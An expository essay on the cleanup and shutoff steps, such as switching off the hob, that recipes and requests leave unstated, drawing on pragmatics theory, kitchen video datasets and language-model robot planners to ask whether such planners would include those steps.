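# Unstated cleanup and shutoff steps in instructions, and what language-model planners make of them

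## What instructions leave out, and what a robot planner needs

Recipes, appliance manuals and spoken requests leave out many of the actions that household tasks involve. Some of these have to come first, such as getting out a pot. Others are needed afterwards, such as turning off the hob, shutting the fridge and washing the pan. Anyone who has cooked before can fill in both kinds. Roboticists now give similar instructions to household robots whose plans come from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words. Such a robot turns off the hob only if its plan includes that action.

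This thirteen-word pasta recipe leaves out a lot: "Boil water. Add the pasta. Drain. Toss with cheese from the fridge. Serve." The table lists each instruction with the actions a robot would have to execute.

| Recipe | Robot's action | In the recipe? |
|---|---|---|
| Boil water. | 1. Put the pot in the sink | unstated |
| | 2. Open the tap | unstated |
| | 3. Close the tap when the pot is full | unstated (shutoff) |
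| | 4. Put the pot on the hob | unstated |
| | 5. Switch on the hob | unstated |
| | 6. Wait until the water boils | stated |
| Add the pasta. | 7. Tip the pasta into the pot | stated |
| | 8. Wait until the pasta is soft | unstated |
| Drain. | 9. Switch off the hob | unstated (shutoff) |
| | 10. Put the colander in the sink | unstated |
| | 11. Pour the pasta and water into the colander | stated |
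| | 12. Tip the pasta back into the pot | unstated |
| Toss with cheese from the fridge. | 13. Open the fridge door | unstated |
| | 14. Take out the cheese | stated |
| | 15. Close the fridge door | unstated (shutoff) |
| | 16. Toss the pasta with the cheese | stated |
| Serve. | 17. Put the pasta on a plate | stated |
| (no line) | 18. Open the fridge door | unstated |
| | 19. Put the rest of the cheese back | unstated (cleanup) |
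| | 20. Close the fridge door | unstated (shutoff) |
| | 21. Wash the colander and put it away | unstated (cleanup) |
| | 22. Wash the pot and put it away | unstated (cleanup) |

The recipe covers six of the 22 actions. Even the full list is somewhat coarse, since washing the colander involves opening and closing the tap.

The sixteen unstated actions differ in what happens if the robot skips them. Skipping an action such as turning on the hob or opening the fridge usually stops the cooking. If the robot skips action 9, turning off the hob, every later action still succeeds and the pasta is served with the hob still burning. The same physical action can be essential to one task and not to another. The robot can finish making dinner without closing the fridge door, but in *PAIR*, a simulated smart home for robots (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a robot asked to "Wash my shirt" must load the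 machine and close its door before it can start the cycle.

### How a language-model planner works

A robot's planner decides which action comes next, and separate software moves the arms and wheels. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe Google's planner as a "high-level brain" that leaves movement to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a short command into motion. The planner therefore decides whether to turn a knob, and the vision-language-action model turns it.

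The planner starts from a request and a list of allowed actions. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built a system, SayCan, that shows the procedure in its plainest form. Every skill on the list has a short text label, such as "find a sponge". A language model scores how likely each label is as the next step, given the request and the steps already chosen. A second model estimates, from the robot's current situation, how likely the robot is to succeed at that skill. SayCan multiplies the two:

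p(skill advances the request) ∝ p(skill succeeds | current state) × p(skill is the right next step | request, steps so far)

The robot executes the skill with the highest product, the program adds that skill's label to the text, and the scoring starts again. The loop ends when the winning label is "done". The project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* gives a short example plan for bringing someone a can of cola: find a can, pick it up, bring it over, done.

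Suppose such a robot has just put the pasta on the plate and the hob is still on. With invented figures, the language model gives "done" a score of 0.5 and "switch off the hob" a score of 0.3. The robot manages to turn the knob nine times in ten, and "done" cannot fail. Multiplying each score by the chance of success gives 0.5 for "done" and 0.27 for "switch off the hob", so the plan ends with the hob on. The estimate of success doesn't prevent this, because it measures whether the robot can turn the knob, and it would be just as high if the hob had to stay on for a sauce. The decision to switch off the hob therefore depends on the language model's score. In SayCan that model receives only text, so the only sign that the hob is on is the earlier line "switch on the hob".

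The planner in *VP-VLA* (2026) splits the request into an ordered list of subtasks at the outset. Pyo and colleagues query their planner every five seconds of simulated time, giving it the request, fresh camera images, the elapsed time and a memory of past subtasks. The planner then starts a new subtask, continues the current one, waits, ends the episode or, where the set-up allows, sends a command to an appliance over the network. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues let the model write its next step in ordinary English. A second language model finds the closest match in meaning among 47,522 allowed action steps, and the program adds that match to the plan before prompting the first model for the next step.

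Household knowledge cannot help with an action that is missing from the planner's list of skills. Ahn and colleagues listed 551 skills, including closing drawers, and the prompt in *VP-VLA* includes "close the drawer" as a sample subtask. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) runs a humanoid robot in a real kitchen with OpenAI's Astra model as planner, and lists its skills as navigation, picking, placing and drawer opening. One request is for forgotten medicine, which turns out to be in a drawer. A planner limited to these skills can open the drawer but has no skill for closing it.

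The signal that ends a plan matters as much, because any step the planner has not taken by then stays undone. Huang and colleagues stop a plan when it reaches a maximum length, when more than half of the model's suggestions for the next step come back empty, or when the best-scoring match falls below a threshold. The simulator of Pyo and colleagues closes an episode as soon as the task succeeds. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark set in a simulated kitchen, requires "serve" as the last action of every plan, so actions 18 to 22 cannot come after the food is served. Hansen and Xu count knowing when a task is done among the hardest problems in robotics. In their examples, tightening a light bulb and tying a rubbish bag, the robot can check the object it has been working on, but checking a plate of pasta would not show whether the hob is still on.

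The planner's household knowledge comes mostly from text, which Ahn and colleagues say developers gathered from the web. Huang and colleagues asked how useful that knowledge is for planning without further training. Their example breaks the request "make breakfast" into steps such as "open fridge", "grab milk" and "close fridge", so it happens to include the closing step. The prompt can also add knowledge. Their procedure finds the most similar task for which a person has already written a plan and places that plan before the request, so a model could copy a closing step from it.

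Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) collected those human-written plans for *VirtualHome* with the problem of omitted steps in mind. They point out that someone explaining to another person how to watch television might say to switch it on and watch from the sofa, leaving out picking up the remote control and sitting down. They therefore asked one round of online workers to describe household activities as they would to a friend. In the next round, workers turned the descriptions into robot programs using a fixed set of blocks, with instructions to include every step that common sense would supply. The simulator can animate switching off and closing as well as switching on and opening, but the sample program for watching television stops at "watch". That is reasonable while someone is still watching, but it leaves out turning the television off. Web text has no second round of workers to add missing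 steps, and researchers call the resulting mismatch between how often things happen and how often text mentions them reporting bias.

### Shutoff steps, cleanup steps, scripts and implicatures

A shutoff step ends a process or closes something the task opened. In the pasta example, the shutoff steps are closing the tap, switching off the hob and closing the fridge door twice. A cleanup step washes, removes or puts away what the task dirtied or took out, such as putting the cheese back or washing the colander and pot. Cleanup can create more shutoff steps. Returning the cheese means opening the fridge again, and "wash", as Lu and colleagues define it for their simulated kitchen, needs running water, so the fridge and tap must be closed afterwards.

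An unstated step is any step that the task requires but the instruction does not mention. Some unstated steps, such as putting the colander in the sink before draining pasta, are neither shutoff nor cleanup. "Requires" is meant broadly here and includes steps that do not affect the food. Leaving the hob on does not change how the pasta tastes, but few cooks would call the job finished. Whether the task requires washing the pot is more debatable, since many households would leave it until morning.

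Readers can fill such gaps from a script, which is shared knowledge of the usual events in a familiar activity and their order. Schank and Abelson (1975) introduced the notion in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* to account for what people know about mundane situations, and used it in a program for understanding. Bower and co-authors (1979), using a restaurant visit as their example, say a script contains standard roles, props, conditions for starting the activity, a sequence in which one action enables the next, and the normal results of success. A pasta script has a cook, a pot and a colander, and boiling the water enables cooking the pasta. Switching off the hob is harder to place because no later action depends on it. It might be part of the sequence anyway, or "the hob is off" might be only one of the normal results. In the second case, a reader could assume the kitchen ends up safe without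 picturing anyone turning the knob.

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the hearer works out by assuming that the speaker is cooperative. The term comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose best-known paper on it is *Logic and Conversation* (1975). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, he expected speakers to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that stage, and he spelled this out in a set of maxims. A reader of the pasta recipe could similarly reason that the writer wants the dinner to go well and would have warned them if the hob had to stay on, so they should turn it off. Scripts work even without a writer. Someone watching a stranger cook through a window can expect the hob to go off at the end, but this involves no implicature because nobody is addressing them.

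### Assuming a step, owing it and doing it

The question "Does the reader infer the unstated step?" combines three questions: whether the reader assumes the step happens, whether they see it as their own duty, and whether they do it.

Assuming that a step will be done, knowing whose job it is and doing it do not always go together. A diner assumes that someone will wash the plates but does not wash them, because the restaurant script gives that job to another role. Two people sharing the pasta recipe can each assume that the other has turned off the hob, and sit down to eat with the gas burning. A cook working alone may know that turning off the hob is their job and still forget. Doing the step does not prove that the person inferred it, either, since people close taps out of habit.

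The second question is the most awkward for a robot. The person who asks for pasta may assume that the robot will turn off the hob, but the planner draws on text whose writers left that step to their readers. A model might correctly answer that the hob should be off after cooking and still produce a plan that doesn't include turning it off. The three questions have different kinds of evidence, and each kind can show different things.

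Theory can explain why writers leave steps out and predict which ones. If writers omit steps that readers would fill in themselves, they would leave out turning off the tap but keep an instruction such as "save a cup of the water". Theory alone cannot establish how often writers do this, or whether they judge their readers correctly.

Text counts measure what writers include. Researchers take recipes that use a hob and count how many include a line for turning it off. This gives a mention rate, which is how often the text states a step when that step is done or due. The rate can be low whether readers always turn the hob off or never do.

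Experiments on readers come closest to measuring what they assume. An experimenter can ask people who have read a recipe whether the hob is off at the end, or time how long they take to read a sentence that presupposes it is off. To learn who readers think should have turned it off, the experimenter has to ask that too.

Kitchen recordings and laboratory tasks show what people do, including when they forget a step. Their reasons are harder to infer from a recording, because a cook who shuts the fridge may be following an unwritten step in the recipe or may dislike an open fridge.

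In text-only tests, a language model answers questions about a household task, or judges or continues a description of one. These tests can show whether the model knows about unstated steps, such as turning off the hob, but not whether it would include them in a plan when asked only to make dinner.

Researchers can learn more by executing the plan action by action, in a simulator or on a robot, and then checking the kitchen for a hob left on or a door left open. The result depends on the model, the list of allowed actions and the rule for ending the plan. If a robot has no skill for closing drawers, for example, a drawer it leaves open is poor evidence about what its planner knows.

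## Theories of why speakers leave out the obvious

Grice's two maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the exchange requires and to give no more than that. The pasta recipe seems to satisfy both, because a reader who has never made the dish needs to be told about the cheese but not about closing the tap once the pot is full.

Grice was unsure about the rule against saying too much. He thought that saying more than necessary might only waste time, and he suspected that another of his maxims, "Be relevant", would already exclude the surplus. But he also thought extra information could do harm by raising side issues or by misleading hearers who think it must have some particular point. For example, a cook who reads "close the fridge door" halfway through a recipe might go and check whether the door sticks.

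Grice wrote his maxims for exchanges of information and said they needed widening to cover directing other people's actions, which is what recipes do. In his examples of practical help, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six, and someone mixing a cake does not expect an oven cloth, although one might be welcome later. By the same standard, "switch off the hob" is useful at only one moment in the pasta recipe, when the cook is already standing in front of the hob.

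The linguist Laurence Horn reduced most of Grice's maxims to two conflicting demands, to say as much as you can and to say no more than you must. The second reflects the speaker's interest in saving effort. A recipe writer can therefore leave out any step that readers will supply for themselves, but Horn's principle does not identify those steps.

Stephen Levinson's *Presumptive Meanings* (2000) comes closer to identifying them. It proposes three rules of thumb that speakers and hearers both rely on. The table gives them in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics*. The pyramid example is Levinson's own, and a LINGUIST List reviewer discusses it. The car examples come from *Availability and Timing of Informativity Inferences* (Rees and Rohde, 2023). The short names on the left are only labels.

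| Rule | Wording | Example | What the hearer assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | "What isn't said, isn't" | "There's a blue pyramid on the red cube" | There is no cone on the red cube |
| Stereotype | "What is expressed simply is stereotypically exemplified" | "Bill stopped the car" | Bill used the brakes |
| Oddity | "What's said in an abnormal way isn't normal" | "Bill caused the car to stop" | Bill did not use the brakes |

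The exclusion rule and the stereotype rule give opposite readings of silence, and recipes rely on both. The pasta recipe mentions neither garlic nor switching off the hob, yet the reader leaves out the garlic and still switches off the hob. According to the LINGUIST List review, the exclusion rule depends on salient contrasts between words. "Cheese" contrasts with "cheese and garlic", which explains why the reader leaves out the garlic. But "drain" contrasts in much the same way with "switch off the hob and drain". Readers can tell the two cases apart because they know from cooking that garlic is optional and switching off the hob is not.

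### Scripts and purposes

Scripts, an idea Schank and Abelson developed at length in *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977), supply that knowledge. They fit the stereotype rule well because a script describes what stereotypically happens. In Rees and Rohde's example, the script for shopping includes paying, so a speaker who describes a trip to the shop need not mention it. This works only if the speaker and the listener both have the script. A teenager who has only used a microwave may not know how long an electric hob stays hot, and an experienced cook could easily forget to explain.

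Readers can also fill gaps from the rest of the instructions. *Doing What You're Told* (Webber, Badler and colleagues, 1992) describes AnimNL, a University of Pennsylvania project to turn written instructions into animations of people carrying them out. In one example, a cook mixes flour, butter and water. The mixture should be a dough if the next verb is "knead" and looser if it is "spread", so the writer can leave out the thickness. Another example is "Steam 2 minutes or until mussels open". The cook learns from the two minutes how long to leave the lid on, which is useful because every look inside lets out steam and delays the cooking.

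Shutoff steps often leave no such clue. No later action in the pasta recipe depends on the hob being off, so no later verb implies that the cook turned it off. Webber and colleagues argue that people who trust a set of instructions expect the conditions for each later part to be in place when they reach it, without extra work. That expectation covers only what the later parts need, so a cook who relied on it alone would have no reason to think about the hob again.

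The purpose of an instruction explains why people open things better than it explains why they close them. In AnimNL, the program attaches a purpose to every action the animated figure commits to, such as going to a door to open it. The main example is "Go into the kitchen to get me the coffee urn". Webber and colleagues note that if the urn is not in sight, people open cabinets until they find it, although the instruction doesn't mention cabinets. The goal of getting the urn explains why they open each cabinet, but not why they would close it.

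A program can instead look for the missing step in a stored plan. *Understanding Natural Language Instructions* (1993), a thesis from the same university, presents an algorithm for instructions of the form "do A to do B". The algorithm checks whether A can match a substep in the plan for B, and works out what must be true for them to match. A stored plan for fetching an urn would include closing the cabinets only if someone had written that substep into it.

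A reader can infer many unstated opening steps from the goal of the request alone. To infer a shutoff step, the reader usually needs a script that already includes it, or another goal such as saving gas or keeping the kitchen safe.

### When a step is worth stating

None of these accounts gives a threshold for how obvious a step must be before a writer can drop it. The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, offers a way to calculate one. In this model, a speaker weighs how much an utterance will tell the listener against the effort of producing it. *What's new?* (Rohde, Futrell and Lucas, 2021) illustrates the trade-off with someone who looks into a room and reports what is there. "The room is full of people" may be worth saying, but "The room is full of air" is true of almost any room, so the listener learns too little to justify the effort.

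Rohde and colleagues add that, as far as they know, researchers had applied the model only to speakers who had already decided to speak. A recipe writer decides whether to include a line at all. The model can handle this choice by treating silence as an utterance that takes no effort to produce.

Let P be the probability that a reader assumes the step without reading about it, and let c be the cost of the line. The value of an utterance is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader arrives at the intended meaning, minus the cost. A reader who sees the line is certain to get the meaning, so:

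value of stating the step = ln 1 − c = −c

value of silence = ln P

Stating the step is worthwhile when −c is greater than ln P, which is the same as:

−ln P > c

The left side is the gain from including the line. It is zero if every reader would assume the step, and it grows as the step becomes less expected. Suppose, for illustration, that c = 0.3. If readers assume a step with probability 0.95, the gain is 0.05, so the writer leaves it out. If the probability is 0.5, the gain is 0.69, so the writer includes it. With this c, the writer includes a step only when P is below e^(−0.3), or about 0.74.

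Writers are not that consistent, and the model allows for this with a number, α, that sets how closely they follow the comparison:

probability of stating the step = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(−ln P − c)))

With α = 10, a writer states the 0.95 step about 8% of the time and the 0.5 step about 98% of the time. With α = 1, the figures are 44% and 60%. The model therefore predicts that writers mention predictable steps less often than unpredictable ones, and a few recipes that mention the hob would not refute it.

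So far the formula counts only understanding, but leaving out a line can also do damage. Let L be the loss if the step does not happen, on the same scale as c. If readers who assume the step also do it, and stating it makes everyone do it, the line prevents an expected loss of (1 − P) times L. The condition becomes:

−ln P + (1 − P)L > c

The table applies this to four steps, again with invented figures and c = 0.3.

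| Step | P | Gain, −ln P | L | Expected loss, (1 − P)L | Total | State it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the fridge | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | no |
| Switch off the hob | 0.95 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | yes |
| Put a lid on the pot | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | yes |
| Save a cup of the cooking water | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | yes |

The fridge and the hob are equally predictable in this example, but only the hob is dangerous enough to justify a line. At P = 0.95, the line becomes worth including when L reaches about 5, or some 17 times the effort of writing it. A kitchen fire is much worse than that, so the formula might seem to require "switch off the hob" in every recipe.

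That conclusion may not hold, because readers may be far more reliable than 95%. Even if L is 1,000, silence is the better choice once P exceeds about 0.9997. L may also be lower, since it is an average over all outcomes and often someone notices the hob before anything burns.

Forgetting also affects the calculation. Suppose that five cooks in a hundred leave the hob on, and four of the five know they should switch it off but forget. Only the other one learns anything from the line. If the line doesn't also remind the four who forget, P is really 0.99 and L has to reach about 29 before the line is worth including. Finally, the person who writes the recipe seldom has to pay for fire damage. A manufacturer might, which would give it more reason to put warnings in its manuals.

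The formula has so many adjustable quantities that it could fit almost any single recipe after the fact. It is more useful for comparing steps, such as two that are equally predictable but differ in how dangerous they are.

### Four predictions

Writers can be expected to mention predictable steps less often than unpredictable ones, and studies of speakers fit this pattern. Rohde and colleagues cite work in which people describing a stabbing were more likely to name the weapon if it was an ice pick than if it was a knife, and more likely to give a banana's colour if it was pink than if it was yellow. They also searched Google's collection of word sequences, where "room(s) full of people" appeared 29,446 times, "room(s) full of zombies" 116 times and "room(s) full of air" only 94 times, although every ordinary room is full of air.

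Those counts depend on how often a situation arises and how often people mention it when it does. Rohde and colleagues multiply the two to get the probability of an utterance. Suppose cooks switch off the hob after 99 meals in 100, and recipes mention that step 5% of the time it happens. Cooks save some cooking water in only 10 meals in 100, but recipes mention that step 90% of the time it happens. The text for those 100 meals would mention the hob about five times and the cooking water nine times. Someone who learned to cook from those counts alone would conclude that saving the water was more common.

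Stating a predictable step should suggest that something is unusual. Readers already assumed the step, so they look for a reason the writer mentioned it. Rees and Rohde cite an experiment in which people who read that a shopper had paid inferred that this shopper did not usually pay. In a recipe for spaghetti carbonara, a cook who reads "switch off the hob" just before "add the eggs" can infer that the eggs should thicken without direct heat. The inference also depends on who is speaking and to whom. If the recipe is for children, readers can attribute the extra line to the age of the audience.

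Writers should state dangerous steps even when readers would assume them. Although an obvious instruction can signal something unusual, a safety warning need not make readers suspicious, because a visible danger explains why it is there. A warning to unplug a toaster before cleaning it does not suggest an unusual toaster. "Close the fridge door" might well suggest an unusual fridge, because most readers can't see what harm leaving the door open for a few seconds would do.

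Readers should not take silence as a request for a step they couldn't predict. A writer who wanted the cook to save a cup of water would gain a lot from saying so, and the reader can therefore conclude from silence that the water may go down the sink. This exclusion rule also applies to some shutoff steps. The owner of a holiday cottage who wants guests to close a valve on the gas bottle every night has to tell them. Cleanup steps are often only partly predictable. If six readers in ten would wash the pot straight after dinner, the other four can infer very little from silence.

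All of these predictions depend on the writer's estimate of P, which is usually based on human readers. Suppose a person would assume the hob step with probability 0.95 and a particular robot planner would assume it with probability 0.5. Even without counting the danger, by the formula it is better to leave the step out for the person and state it for the robot, so someone who talks to the robot as they would to a friend will leave out an instruction it needs.

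### Is the duty to switch off the hob an implicature?

Even if we can predict that a writer will leave something unsaid, we still need to explain what the omission conveys. Grice set three conditions for a conversational implicature. The hearer presumes that the speaker is cooperative, the speaker's words fit that presumption only if the speaker believes some further thing, and the speaker expects the hearer to be able to work this out.

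A recipe writer clearly meets the conditions about cooperation and about the reader's ability, but it is less clear that the writer must believe anything about the hob. They might have left out the line about switching it off because they expect the reader to do it, or because they think a recipe is about food and kitchen safety is the reader's own business. Either writer would be cooperative and would produce the same recipe. Grice accepted that a hearer may find several explanations for a remark and that what it implicates is then somewhat indeterminate, so this doubt does not rule out an implicature.

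Linguists also use cancellation as a test for implicatures, since a speaker can withdraw an implicature without contradicting what they said. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker whose words suggest doubt about seeing something red can add that they do not mean to imply any. The unstated instruction to switch off the hob seems to pass this test. "Serve the pasta and leave the hob on for the sauce" makes sense, and the cook no longer has to switch it off.

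But "leave the hob on" withdraws the suggestion and also gives the cook a new instruction. A fairer test would be "Serve the pasta. I don't mean to imply that you should switch off the hob." This is odd to write, and a sensible cook would still switch off the hob. In Grice's example, a driver who has run out of petrol hears that there is a garage round the corner, which implicates that the garage may be open. If the speaker adds "but I don't know whether it's open", the driver no longer has a reason to assume so. The cook, however, still has a reason to switch off the hob after the writer has withdrawn any suggestion of doing so.

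Passing the test would not prove much anyway, because new information can also cancel expectations that involve no speaker. If the stranger seen cooking through a window starts frying onions, the watcher no longer expects the stranger to turn off the hob.

Another test is reinforcement. A speaker can usually state an implicature outright without sounding repetitive, as in "Some of the guests left, but not all of them". "He is a bachelor and he is unmarried" does sound repetitive, because being unmarried is part of the meaning of "bachelor". "Serve the pasta and switch off the hob" sounds fine, so switching off the hob is not part of the meaning of "serve". But the test doesn't show that switching off the hob is an implicature, because "Serve the pasta and phone your mother" also sounds fine, and telling someone to serve pasta doesn't implicate a phone call.

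A more serious objection is that the duty to switch off the hob holds even if nobody asked for the meal. People who make pasta for themselves without a recipe have this duty, and so does a visitor who finds a burner lit in an empty kitchen. Nobody in either case has said anything that could carry an implicature. The duty seems to come from the danger of an unattended flame and from the rule that whoever lights a burner looks after it. On this view, the writer leaves out the step because readers already have the duty, and implicature may explain only the omission.

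This objection fits the speech act formula rather well. P is the probability that readers assume the step before they see any line about it. The formula takes P as an input and does not explain where it comes from.

A follower of Levinson can grant that the duty exists before anyone speaks and still maintain that the request includes it. By the stereotype rule, "make some pasta" is a request to make pasta in the usual way, which ends with turning the hob off. The standing duty is part of why that is usual. The doubt about what the writer must believe also matters less here, because for Levinson it would be enough that people who hear the request normally take it this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his presumptive meanings as apparently the hearer's meanings, which come from the hearer's own assumptions. Grice's generalized implicatures, by contrast, are meanings that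 the speaker intends.

Suppose the friend makes the pasta but leaves the burner on. If turning it off is only a standing duty, the friend did what the host asked but was also careless. Under Levinson's rule, the friend has not fully done what the host asked. The rule may also help settle whose job a step is, because everyone in the kitchen has some duty to prevent a fire, but the host asked only one person to cook.

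This defence is weakest at the end of the activity. A hearer told that "Bill stopped the car" can assume that he used the brakes, because that is how people stop cars, but has much less reason to assume that he then turned off the engine. Switching off the hob could be part of how people make pasta, like braking, or something they do afterwards, like turning off the engine. Washing the pot seems more like turning off the engine. To apply Levinson's rule to these steps, we would need evidence about where people think making pasta ends.

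One way to tell the two accounts apart is to change the wording of the request. A standing duty should be the same whether the host says "make some pasta" or "see to it that some pasta ends up cooked". According to Levinson's oddity rule, the roundabout version suggests that the usual way of making pasta may not apply. If that version made people less sure that the request included switching off the hob, that would be evidence for his account, though the step would still not meet Grice's original definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists disagree about which properties a default interpretation must have. Some of the dispute over whether to call this an implicature is about what the word means.

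What a household robot's developers have to build depends on whether a request for pasta already includes switching off the hob. If it does, a planner that interprets requests as people do should put the step in its plan. If the step comes only from a standing duty, the responsibility for the hob that an adult feels in any kitchen whatever the request, developers have to supply that duty separately, for example as a rule that applies to every task involving heat.

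## Counts of what recipes, manuals and requests say

If writers leave out whatever readers would assume anyway, recipes should mention switching off the hob less often than an unexpected step such as saving a cup of the cooking water. No published study seems to report how often recipes, manuals or how-to pages mention turning off a hob, closing a tap or shutting a fridge, so this prediction appears to be untested.

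Researchers have made similar observations about other steps, without giving figures. Lu and colleagues write that recipes rarely mention washing dirty eggshells before cracking the eggs. Mizrahi and Shahaf (2021) write in *50 Ways to Bake a Cookie* that many recipes leave out rinsing grains and letting meat rest. These steps all affect the food, so recipe writers have more reason to mention them than to mention turning off the hob. Instructions to turn off the hob may be even rarer, but only a count could confirm this.

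### Counting shutoff steps in recipes

A good place to start would be Mizrahi and Shahaf's own collection of 18,976 recipes for 98 popular dishes, downloaded from the website Allrecipes. They split the text into single actions, with an average of 12.65 per recipe. Searching these for "turn off" and "switch off" would take a few minutes.

Deciding which results count would take longer. "Turn off the heat and leave the rice to stand for ten minutes" states the shutoff step, but the writer includes it because the rice finishes cooking that way. "Remove the pan from the heat" sounds similar, but the burner may stay on. To find out whether writers remind readers to turn off the heat for safety, a coder would have to separate the lines that serve the cooking from those that don't.

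The coder would also have to exclude recipes that don't use the hob, such as green salad. Words such as "boil" and "fry" usually show which recipes do.

One reason nobody has done this may be that people who study recipes focus on food. Mizrahi and Shahaf's program groups similar instructions from different recipes only if they share enough ingredients, and "turn off the oven" mentions none. Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *PizzaCommonSense*, had online workers describe the food that goes into and comes out of each step in 1,087 recipes with "pizza" in the title. The workers wrote "NA" for steps that involve no food, such as preheating the oven, and turning the oven off would get the same label.

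The closest published figure concerns a different safety step. In *Evaluating food safety risk messages in popular cookbooks*, Levine, Chaves and Chapman (2017) examined 1,497 recipes from best-selling cookbooks, all for dishes made with raw meat, poultry, seafood or eggs. Only 123 recipes (8.2%) gave the internal temperature that the food should reach, and only 89 of those gave a safe temperature.

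This result fits poorly with the prediction that writers state dangerous steps. Undercooked chicken can make people ill, and most readers probably wouldn't use a thermometer without being told. By the formula for when a step is worth stating, nearly every recipe should tell them to use one. Perhaps many cookbook writers judge chicken by its colour and never thought of the thermometer. If so, writers don't always leave out a step because they trust the reader to do it.

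### Film of people cooking

Film can show whether cooks turn things off, which recipes can't. *The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset* (Damen, Doughty and colleagues, 2020) describes 55 hours of film from 32 people, who wore a head-mounted camera on every visit to their own kitchen for at least three days. Each person was alone, so shutting the fridge was always their job. Afterwards they watched the film and said aloud what they had been doing. They produced 39,596 phrases, averaging 2.8 words each, or about one phrase for every five seconds of film.

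Annotators marked the start and end only of actions that the participants had mentioned, so the resulting labels are not the full record of what happened in the kitchen that they appear to be. Damen and colleagues noticed that participants mentioned opening things more often than closing them, and they suggest that the narrator's attention had already moved to the next goal. They don't say how large the difference was, but one of their sample transcripts contains an example.

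| Seconds into the film | What the participant said | Closing step now due |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | open fridge | close fridge |
| 6.0 | take milk | |
| 9.3 | put milk | |
| 10.9 | open cupboard | close cupboard |
| 12.7 | take bowl | |
| 15.1 | open drawer | close drawer |

If this person shut all three during the extract, the narration includes every opening but none of the closings. Only the film could confirm that, because the person may have left the cupboard open or shut the drawer later. Six phrases are weak evidence, and participants did often mention closing things. *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (2018), an earlier paper on the same dataset, gives opening and closing cupboards, drawers and fridges as examples of frequent combinations.

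The missing closings are still informative because Damen and colleagues had asked participants to report their own actions, not to instruct a reader who would shut the fridge anyway. Their written guidance even included "close" as a sample verb. People may therefore leave out closing steps partly because they pay little attention to them, whether or not they have a reader in mind. The same may be true of recipe writers, who would then be omitting some steps without having judged what their readers know.

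A full count of closings needs evidence that doesn't depend on what people remember to say, and sound could provide it. *Epic-Sounds* (2023) adds 78,366 sound labels to a larger version of the kitchen films, with 700 videos and 100 hours of footage. *HD-EPIC* (Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues, 2025) labels sounds in a newer set of 156 kitchen videos, including "running water". When the water stops, someone has almost certainly closed the tap, whether or not they mention it. If the water stops 100 times and the person mentions closing the tap 60 of those times, the narration's mention rate for that step is 60%. Nobody seems to have made this comparison with the real labels.

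Perrett and colleagues also collected the recipes that their nine participants cooked from, with any changes the participants made. There are 69 recipes with an average of 6.6 steps each, and the films contain 59,454 labelled actions, or about 130 for every recipe step. But the participants filmed everything they did in the kitchen for at least three days, not only the cooking, and the average action lasts two seconds, so a line such as "chop the tomato" can cover dozens of actions. The ratio therefore doesn't show that recipes mention less than 1% of the actions needed to follow them.

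To get a mention rate for turning off the hob, a coder could keep the recipes that use one, find where the cook turns it off in each film, and check whether the written recipe includes that step. If five of 50 such recipes included it, the rate would be 10%, but with so few recipes the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. Thousands of recipes on Allrecipes would give a tighter estimate, but the coder would have to assume that the cooks turned off the hob.

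Perrett and colleagues label the preparation for each step, which recipes tend to leave out. Before "chop tomato", for example, the cook takes the tomato out of storage, washes it, and gets a knife and chopping board. They found such preparation for 93.1% of recipe steps. It averaged 54.5 seconds, compared with 78.2 seconds for the steps themselves. The definition covers whatever gets the cook ready for a step, so it doesn't obviously include washing the board afterwards.

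*Ego-METAS* (2026) also labels cleanup in film, with 192 segments of cleanup and 16 of serving in its footage of people making a salad. Excluding background footage, cleanup accounts for about one segment in seven but only 6% of the time, because the average cleanup segment lasts six and a half seconds. People seem to tidy in short bursts rather than all at once at the end. This makes a mention rate harder to define, because a single line such as "clean up as you go" could cover all 192 segments, and a researcher would have to decide whether to count it as one mention or 192.

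### The same chore described for a friend and for a robot

A researcher could also compare two written versions of the same chore. The *VirtualHome* collection of Puig and colleagues contains 1,814 descriptions written as if to a friend and 2,821 robot programs meant to be complete, including extra programs for selected tasks. The average description has 21.9 words and the average program has 11.6 steps, or fewer than two words per step. Even a short instruction like "open fridge" takes two words, so many descriptions must leave steps out.

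A researcher could use the collection to count how often descriptions leave out shutoff steps, by checking every program that contains "switch off" against its matching description. Puig and colleagues chart how often the 50 most common actions appear in the programs, but they don't make this comparison.

The programs also omit steps. Puig and colleagues asked five workers to rate each of 100 programs, and the ratings classed 64% as complete, 28% as lacking minor steps and 8% as lacking important ones. The paper's example of a minor step is walking to a chair before sitting in it, and its example of an important one is filling a glass before drinking from it. In both examples a later action depends on the missing step, so a rater guided by them could easily approve a program that leaves the television on. If some programs omit a shutoff step that their descriptions also omit, the count would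 miss those cases and the mention rate would be too high.

People also disagree about what cleanup involves. Puig and colleagues compared programs for the same activity by finding the longest series of steps that two programs share in the same order. Any two of the 128 programs for watching television shared 3.65 steps on average, compared with 0.76 for the 42 programs called "clean". Some of these workers may have had different rooms in mind. Even so, a researcher must decide which steps cleaning requires before counting how many a description leaves out.

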